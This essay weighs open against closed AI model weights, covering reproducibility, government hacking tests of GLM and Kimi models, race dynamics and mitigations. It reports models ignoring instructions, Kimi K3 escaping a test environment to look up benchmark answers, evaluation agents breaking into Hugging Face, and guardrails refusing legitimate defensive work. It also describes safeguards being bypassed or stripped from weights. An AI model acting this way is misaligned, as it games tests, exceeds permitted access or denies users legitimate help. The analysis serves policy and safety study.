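The strongest argument for open weights in science is that closed models disappear quickly. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of papers using closed models from the three main companies relied on at least one version that its maker had since marked for retirement or shut down. In 1,348 papers, every such model had already been shut down. Poor record-keeping makes this worse, since only 14% of researchers' mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that used OpenAI's models, in which none could be fully reproduced.

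With a saved copy of the weights, another laboratory can repeat an experiment years later, although differences in hardware and software may change the results slightly. But it can't recreate the model from the weights alone, or always explain what it finds. Open weights are little better than a closed model for questions that depend on the training data, such as whether a model did well on a test because it had seen the questions during training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of bias, where researchers have to compare the model with its training data to learn whether it has amplified a prejudice or only copied it.

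Relying on a few companies also carries risks, but different ones. When OpenAI retires a model, experiments that used it can't be rerun. If Meta stopped releasing weights, researchers could keep using the Llama models they had saved, but these would gradually become less like the systems people use. Dunivin's figures suggest that researchers can switch suppliers fairly quickly, as many did when Qwen improved, though switching to Qwen makes them depend on Alibaba instead.

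Fully open models have even fewer suppliers. In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left because he wanted to work on very large models. The chair of its board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said that Ai2 would continue with Olmo and that the NSF project was unaffected. GeekWire reported that Microsoft hired Farhadi and two other researchers soon afterwards, and that all three were to keep their posts at the University of Washington. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists one of them, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, as a leader of the NSF project. If Ai2 stopped developing Olmo, researchers could build on Instella, Apertus or Marin instead of starting again.

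Companies could also support some of this research without releasing anything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes an arrangement in which outsiders can run any analysis on a closed model but can't copy its weights. Academics could then trace calculations, compare probabilities or test the effects of fine-tuning in models far larger than they can run themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric, another NSF-supported service, already offers free access of this kind to the inner workings of open-weight models.

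To repeat the Olmo memory study on a closed model, however, researchers would also need the model's old checkpoints, its training data and a lot of the company's computing time. The company would have to give permission and promise to keep the same version available for anyone who wanted to check the result. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed provider that makes such a promise.

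## What are the risks of opening a powerful system's development?

The best-documented risk is misuse, and a developer can't take back what people have already downloaded. In 2026, government institutes found that the best open-weight models could carry out parts of a cyberattack on their own, an ability the best closed models had reached a few months earlier. Openness may also make developers race each other and neglect safety, though the argument for this is mostly theoretical. Keeping a powerful system closed is also risky, since it could leave a few companies or governments in sole control of it.

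### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs its model on its own machines can watch how people use it, close an attacker's account, strengthen a weak safeguard for every customer at once, or switch the model off. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). A company can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computer, and people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk from highly capable models "persistent and irreversible".

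When Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it admitted that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Releasing a model openly also makes its unintended faults permanent. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The developer, Z.ai, can try to correct this in its next model, but people will keep using the copies they have.

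A developer cannot undo the release of a model that it later finds dangerous. If it instead keeps the model closed and finds it harmless, the developer can still release it later, having lost only some time.

### How well open-weight models can hack

Most of the public test results concern hacking. A study that AISI published in July 2026 used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen of them suited a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight called for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind of test required a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. The attack on one of these, a company network with about 20 machines, required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about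 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

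The simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones because they had no active defenders or security software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI had fewer networks than short tasks, so it treated the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also found the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, along with the patches that fix them. The model must turn a flaw into the most powerful working attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, compared with 38% for Claude Opus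 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April. CAISI turned off some of the closed models' safeguards for this test, so the scores compare what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer could get from them.

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. On ExploitBench, however, it never ran code of the attacker's choice, which the leading models did on an average of 20 of the 41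 flaws.

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

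Fasano and colleagues published this work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other evaluators also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

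According to a summary dated 16 October on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. This estimate and AISI's used different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind since AISI's study. AISI had warned in July that its result couldn't predict whether open models would match the large gains Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. According to Anthropic's evidence, GLM-5.3 had matched much of those gains by September.

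### What a release adds to the danger

A capable model may add little danger if attackers could already do the same things without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors, calls this added danger "marginal risk" and sets out six steps for estimating it.

Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its public code before the corrected browser reaches users. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would require only one click from a victim.

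| Step | Applied to the Firefox exploits |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the threat | Criminals attack people who are still waiting for the corrected browser |
| Existing risk | Skilled people could already work back from a published fix to the flaw |
| Existing defences | Automatic updates, which arrive after the fix is public |
| Evidence of added risk | An open-weight model did the work for about $1,000; the figure to set beside it is the cost with a closed model or a human expert |
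| Possible new defences | Ship fixes sooner, or publish them only when they ship |
| Uncertainty | Whether criminals would find enough victims, and profit, before the update arrives |

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects including biological weapons, hacking, disinformation and scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They also thought the added risk was low in some cases, such as when a model repeats biological facts already on Wikipedia. Still, their survey is better evidence that nobody had measured the risk properly than that the risk was small.

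A low estimate of the added hacking risk is now hard to defend if open models are compared with web search, because a search engine doesn't build the exploit. Compared with closed models, the added risk depends on how well the closed models' safeguards hold. If attackers could easily misuse Claude or GPT, an open-weight model of similar ability would add little risk, but tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that misusing them isn't easy.

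The added risk also depends on which open-weight models are already out. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed that it was too late to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. On this view one more release hardly matters, but a year of releases can add up to a large difference even when each one adds little. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American test, against 24% for GLM-5.2. A developer who compares each model only with the last open one will usually find a modest difference.

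There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than US models did, and in more detail. The nonprofit SaferAI reported that the model refused none of its biology or hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the answers may be wrong. These results don't show whether GLM-5.2 would help someone do anything they couldn't do with a good library.

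Real-world attacks would be the most direct evidence of risk. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. By the end of the month, Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he described a run of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". He saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since people were hurrying to patch the internet.

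The scarcity of attacks traced to open models proves little, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The many newly disclosed security flaws don't prove much either, since defenders often find them. Axios reports one actual attack, an automated one on Taiwan's government. Researchers at the security firm Dream found that open-source AI agents had played a part in it. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this case doesn't clearly count against open weights.

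### Do people who want to do harm have the skill?

Goertzel and Pitt were reassured in 2012 that terrorist groups rarely have the skill to use dangerous public knowledge. This protection lasts only while that skill is scarce, and users need less of it when a model can carry out an attack instead of only explaining it. Kimi K3 carried out a simulated attack that would have taken an expert about 20 hours.

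Kimi K3 failed nine times out of ten, but attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2. Assuming that a run with Kimi K3 costs $50 and an expert charges $100 an hour, an attacker would spend an average of $500 for each success with the model, compared with $2,000 for the expert. On a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

Would-be attackers lack more than skill. The test gave Kimi K3 its initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, so it needs 160 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight. That is more than a typical home computer has, though anyone can rent suitable machines. Attackers must also choose targets, profit from what they steal and avoid arrest.

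Goertzel and Pitt's argument therefore still holds to some extent, more for biology than for hacking. Making a biological weapon takes materials and practical laboratory work, which nobody can download. A hacker can do nearly everything on a computer, where an AI agent can do it too. The argument never covered criminal gangs and governments that already employ skilled hackers, and for them a capable model mainly saves time and money.

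### What defenders gain

Axios reported that AI agents OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails stopped leading US models from helping. A filter that looks for signs of hacking can easily misclassify a victim studying an attack as someone planning one.

The case complicates the arguments both for and against openness. OpenAI had kept its models' weights private, but this did not prevent the break-in. The victim got help from a model that evaluators had criticised for its weak safeguards.

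Defenders have another reason to want open weights. A company that runs a model on its own machines can use it to analyze the records of a break-in, which may contain passwords or customers' data, without sending them to anyone else.

Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It has also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Closed models can also do this. The organisations given Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

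AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If the next jump in hacking ability reaches open models after four months, the owners of vulnerable systems have four months to find and fix the flaws that the new models can exploit.

### How openness could tighten a race

Bostrom is concerned less with criminals than with the developers themselves. By openness he means publishing code, algorithms and ideas continuously and as soon as is practicable. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. He thinks this would harm safety in two ways:

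- **The leader can't pause.** Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design, build and test, and work on it can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished. A leader with a one-month margin would lose its place by doing that work.
- **The leader can't accept a handicap.** If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a leader with a large margin might still use the safe version for a while. In a close race, it might hand the lead to someone less careful.

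The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

Openness could also bring advanced AI sooner, which would leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expects safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so more openness would mainly speed up other AI research. He thinks the effect would be modest, and he sees benefits as well as risks in faster progress. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a lot if AI that prevents deaths arrived earlier. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to accept a delay that makes catastrophe less likely.

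Bostrom was writing in 2017, before companies began releasing the weights of large language models, and his argument applies more to releasing weights than to publishing methods. Mertens and colleagues found that computation explained most of the progress in these models and that differences between companies' methods explained little. Publishing the methods alone would therefore narrow a leader's margin only slightly, whereas publishing the weights would narrow it far more, because they contain the result of all the computation used in training. Every rival would immediately have the leader's current ability, although it would still need its own data centre to train something better.

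Today's leading companies keep their best weights private, but they face pressure from open-weight models close behind them. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. If a company paused for six months, anyone might then be able to download a model as good as the one it was still testing. Openness is only part of the pressure, though, because closed rivals would probably have overtaken the company sooner.

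### A race with numbers

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this concern into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
2. Safety costs speed. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI determines what happens to everyone.
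3. The result is good with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A good result is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins. If it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, its rival could win with any safety level below 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the rival, while the leader's safe victory would be worth only 0.5 to it, so the rival would cut its safety and overtake the leader.

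The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.8. The rival would now have to go below 0.4 to win. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 0.4, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader can hold its position is

*s* = gap ÷ *e*

with a maximum of 1.

| Leader's gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
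| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |

If openness halved the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 60%. The last row also has a gap of 0.2 but no risk, because the teams care less about who wins. Openness might reduce enmity if it convinced rivals that everyone would share the benefits. Bostrom thinks openness about goals is probably desirable.

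The model also implies that teams are less careful when they know more about each other. Suppose that *e* is still 0.5 and each of the two teams' capabilities is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the average gap between them is one-sixth, the leader's average safety level is one-third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. A team that doesn't know how its capability compares has less reason to cut safety, because the cut may not change who wins.

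All these figures are illustrative. The model also assumes that one winner decides everything, that nobody gets a second chance and that all safety work slows development. But some safety work makes a system more useful, such as by making it follow instructions more reliably, and a team would do that work even in a close race.

### Secrecy and investment

Goertzel holds that secrecy feeds arms races. A government that can't see what its rival has built may overestimate it. In the late 1950s, many American politicians feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States was ahead.

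Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can accommodate a team that misjudges its lead. A leader that is 0.4 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead would needlessly cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.4. Their result about information compares teams that know the truth with teams that know they are ignorant, so it doesn't cover teams that are confidently wrong. Whether openness calms a race or intensifies it depends partly on what the developers would otherwise believe about each other.

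Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on a slowdown. Goertzel and Pitt argued that a country could break a ban on AGI research unnoticed, whereas nuclear tests have physical effects that can be detected from far away. They feared that a ban that many countries broke would only move the work to "rogue nations". Very large data centres are easier to spot than the kind of project they had in mind, but outsiders can't tell from a building what its owners are training.

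Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has worked in the White House, argues that open weights slow investment because rivals who didn't pay for training can undercut the developer. Bostrom makes the more general point that firms have less reason to pay for research if they can't keep the profits. But he says they might still fund it, because they need their own researchers to make use of other people's ideas, they can sell products that complement a free one, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He thinks openness could either raise or lower research spending overall.

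If open weights have slowed investment so far, the effect hasn't been large enough to stop rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about five-fold a year from 2020, including the years when Llama and DeepSeek models were available for download. Even if Ball is right, a slower race could still be close, so his argument is a better answer to Bostrom's worry about time to prepare than to Bostrom's worry about the leader's margin.

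### Who controls a closed AGI?

Elizabeth Seger's 2023 report warned against expecting the benefits of open-source software from AI. But she thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they keep power from ending up in very few hands, Newsroom America reports. Elon Musk gave the same reason when he helped to found OpenAI, saying the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

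Developers of closed models already have some of this power. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do and for whom, while people with an open model can change its behaviour to suit themselves. Hugging Face experienced the effects of this difference in an emergency. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at building exploits. The two companies therefore have a say in who gets the best tools for defence. An AGI that could do most intellectual work would give its owner the same kind of control over much more of the economy.

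Open weights would spread that control only to people who could run the model. Bostrom expects that if everyone had the same algorithms, influence would depend on computing power and so go largely to people and governments that are already rich and powerful. Whether this is an improvement depends on who would otherwise have control. Existing governments may be preferable to a small laboratory that happened to make the decisive discovery. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues likewise expect open models to increase competition among companies that build on them but do little to reduce concentration among chip makers and computing providers.

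Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would keep each other in check. He notes that competition among humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Several AIs might likewise compete without any of them serving people.

He sees a further danger in technologies that make attack much easier than defence. Suppose it became cheap to engineer a microbe that destroys the natural environment, but protecting against it remained extremely expensive. If many independent groups could make the microbe, one of them would probably release it eventually, by accident or on purpose. Controls might be easier to agree on if fewer groups held advanced AI. Hacking is less one-sided, because developers can copy a software fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. The argument for spreading access is therefore stronger where defences can be copied as easily as attacks.

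The best-known participants in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, sells chips to the people who run them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who urges caution, sells access to closed models. So does OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 about open-weight models with strong hacking capabilities. Their arguments may still be right, but their financial interests are a reason to give more weight to the government tests.

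### When unfinished work is public

A developer that trains a model in private can test the finished model before anyone else gets a copy. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, though customers could already use the model. Bad enough results could in principle have changed that plan. If Moonshot had published every checkpoint during training, people would have had the weights before either institute could test the finished model.

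Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will gain during training, so an open project might discover a dangerous one in a checkpoint that is already public. The project could stop training, but another group with enough chips could continue from the last checkpoint, using the public code and data recipe. That checkpoint would probably also have few safeguards, because developers usually wait until the later stages of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

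Open development also gives rivals more information than an open release does. They can see how far the project has come and which experiments failed, and they can start copying a good idea months before the model is finished. Bostrom's definition of openness describes open development, so his concern about a shrinking lead applies more strongly to it than to a company that publishes weights after keeping them private for several months.

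The Firefox exploits show that attackers can learn from work in progress on ordinary software. An open AGI project would face the same problem whenever it repaired a security flaw or a weak safeguard in public. It would also have to watch for hostile contributors like the one who planted the backdoor in xz.

The risk of opening development depends on how close the unfinished system is to being dangerous. OpenCog's code from 2008 was harmless because it was nowhere near an AGI. Marin's training run used far less computation than the largest closed ones, so an intermediate copy of its model is unlikely to give attackers anything they can't already get from GLM-5.3. Publishing intermediate copies would be much riskier for a project that was ahead of everyone else, because they would be the first public models with whatever new abilities appeared.

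## Can a project keep the benefits of openness and limit the risks?

A project can keep much of the benefit of openness while making misuse harder, but every option tried so far either gives up some benefit or stops only some attackers. Some options delay or change what the public can download, while others keep the weights private and open the rest of the project. The right choice depends partly on whether the project works in public from the start, because a safeguard added after training does not affect checkpoints that people have already downloaded.

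### Holding back the weights for a while

In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a few groups, then widens access as the model passes tests. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it watched for misuse. The developer can change its mind as long as it holds the weights, and at the end the public gets everything an ordinary open release would provide.

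The best-known recent case is Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The company had trained the model to find security flaws, but its hacking ability grew faster than expected, according to Z.ai's model card. Its score on the ExploitBench hacking test was 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios reported that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

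Z.ai released the full model's 753 billion weights on 28 August, a day after a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion. The model card gives no results from the two weeks of testing, and KIberblick concluded that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

The hold probably did little to prevent misuse. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run on the company's own machines, so only the trained refusals would have come with the weights, and Fasano and colleagues found these easy to bypass. The hold also added only two weeks to the lag between closed and open models, which AISI had estimated at four to seven months, so defenders had only 7% to 12% more time to prepare.

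A delay is more useful if the developer spends it testing what a hostile user could do with the weights. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run such tests. Its staff fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than models people could already use, and released it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, see some sense in this approach but object that the company assessed its own model, without outside oversight, against a baseline that keeps changing. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. They propose shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

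One proposal is to give some model weights only to verified users. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. Someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

Staged release works better for projects that publish a finished model than for those that develop one in public. A project such as Marin, which works in public by default, shares its work before it has a finished model to hold back. It could publish its code and logs immediately but delay each checkpoint until somebody had tested it. Outsiders could still correct the code during training, but they would have to wait to examine what the model had learned.

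### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is the option best suited to open development. A model that has only learned to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and people with the weights can recover it. Filtering also protects unfinished checkpoints, which usually precede refusal training.

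The best controlled evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who worked with EleutherAI and AISI. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, and for some of them filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models knew much less about that subject but did just as well on unrelated tests.

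The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant text. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, so filtering protects less when the missing facts are easy to find.

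Moonshot has tried filtering on a much larger model and for a different danger. Its earlier model Kimi K3 had safeguards, but they didn't stop it from trying to build exploits in the joint British and American tests published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

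| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. DeepSeek's open model also scored higher than the filtered Kimi, so an attacker could use that instead. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the released model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The comparison doesn't show how much better the unfiltered version would have done.

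Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specialised facts, which a developer can remove without making the model worse at most other things. Hacking relies on general programming skill, which customers want. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that GLM-5.3's training rewarded it for finding flaws, and that its ability to exploit them rose further than Z.ai had intended. A developer would struggle to prevent that by deleting documents about attacks.

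The method also does not address how a model behaves on its own. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and a model can do that without helping a criminal.

A fully open project could publish its filter so that outsiders could look for dangerous text it missed and harmless text it removed. But someone could also take the public recipe, switch the filter off and train the model again. For a model like Marin's, that would cost about $6 million in computation, which is too much for most criminals but not for a government.

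### Can safeguards survive modification?

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive changes to a model's weights. Others are trying to erase dangerous knowledge from trained models, a technique called "unlearning". A reliable method would keep nearly all the benefits of open weights, since anyone could still download the model, study it and adapt it for harmless purposes.

As of 2026, no approach withstands every attack. Defences have also looked stronger in their inventors' tests than in independent ones. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes in the evaluation could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail. Petropoulos and colleagues report complaints that such techniques either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but they think it is far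 too early to give up on them and want developers to invest more.

Safeguarding open weights is difficult partly because the developer has to build the defence before release. Once the weights are public, attackers can keep trying new methods against a defence that no longer changes. A safeguard that blocked harmful fine-tuning might also block some of the harmless fine-tuning that researchers and companies want to do.

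For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should ask what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. Seger and colleagues recommend that risk assessments also consider what dangerous abilities someone could add by fine-tuning.

### Using a model without holding its weights

Seger and colleagues argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, at least at first, and that developers can pursue many of the same goals in other ways. Their main alternative is structured access, in which outsiders use the model through a connection the developer controls. The simplest form is an ordinary API, but a researcher or auditor could have wider permissions suited to their work. Seger and colleagues also suggest secure collaborations to speed up useful research, and democratic oversight to give the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI.

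A company that does not release its model publicly keeps control over who uses it and how. OpenAI and Anthropic apply this idea to security work through registration schemes for their best hacking models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is good evidence that defenders can benefit without a public release.

When a developer can withdraw a model, users can lose access because of something someone else did. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reportedly got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), so researchers using Fable 5 had to stop that work. No government could have cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

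Screening can also hinder legitimate work. KIberblick mentions a commercial model that refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source program for the program's maintainer.

How much structured access helps academics depends on the level of access, because much of their research needs more than a model's answers. Structured access does even less to limit concentrated power, because the company still decides who gets access. A public panel that could only advise would not change this. Democratic oversight would matter more if the panel could block a release or require the company to serve a group it had turned away.

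### Opening everything except the weights

A developer could publish its training software, tests, safety tools and rules for making decisions while keeping the trained model private. This would preserve the best-supported benefit of openness, since openness has improved ordinary code more reliably than it has improved trained models.

Testing software is a good candidate for open release. AISI publishes Inspect, its program for evaluating models, as open source. Other organisations can use it on open or closed models and contribute new tests. If someone finds a mistake in how a test scores answers, everyone who uses the program can benefit from the correction.

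Publishing safety tools might also help attackers, who could study a filter's code to find a way past it. Anderson's model of software security suggests that defenders may gain just as much from seeing the code. A filter that runs on the developer's machines is also easy to update.

Outsiders could share control of the public code as well. Chip makers contributed more to PyTorch after Meta handed it to the Linux Foundation, although the code was already public. An AGI project could give a foundation control over its training software while keeping the weights. Rivals would learn something from the software, but they would still need the computing power to train a model.

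Contributors to such a project would find some faults hard to fix, because people often have to run a model to see what is wrong with it, as they did with Phi-4. The developer would have to run outsiders' tests for them or give them structured access. Academics could invent faster software, as the Stanford group did with FlashAttention, but they couldn't trace calculations in the developer's own model.

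Seger and colleagues want detailed standards for when developers should release each component, based on the risks of different combinations. For example, training code alone may add little danger, but it could be more dangerous alongside a nearly finished checkpoint that someone could continue training.

### The proposals that rely on an open project

Goertzel and Pitt worried about a different risk, that an AGI might be hostile or indifferent to people. They made nine proposals to improve the odds that it will be friendly, and they say only that some of these assume an open project. A closed lab could follow most of them. It could design an AGI that can learn ethics, teach it in stages, give it stable goals and keep people closely involved when it improves itself. It could also develop ethical theory alongside the software, and start early, while progress is still slow. The remaining proposals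 depend more on outsiders.

Goertzel and Pitt want to link a young AGI to the "Global Brain", meaning the network of people, computers and information on the internet. Many people could then teach it ethics at once, for instance by playing alongside it in virtual worlds. The AGI might pay more attention to players whom other people seemed to accept. Microsoft ran a crude version of public teaching in March 2016 by letting a chatbot called Tay learn from conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Tay didn't weigh its teachers by how others treated them, so its failure is stronger evidence against unfiltered public teaching than against the full proposal.

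They also want people with opposing views to work out shared values for the AGI. Small groups would explore possible futures together in detail, as negotiators did in South Africa at the end of apartheid. The aim is to blend their views so that everyone recognises enough of their own, rather than to average them.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested part of this idea by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did equally well on language and maths. Participants voted on short statements rather than exploring scenarios together, so the process was closer to the averaging that Goertzel and Pitt wanted to avoid. Anthropic is a closed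 lab, so the experiment also shows that the public can help choose a model's values without having its weights.

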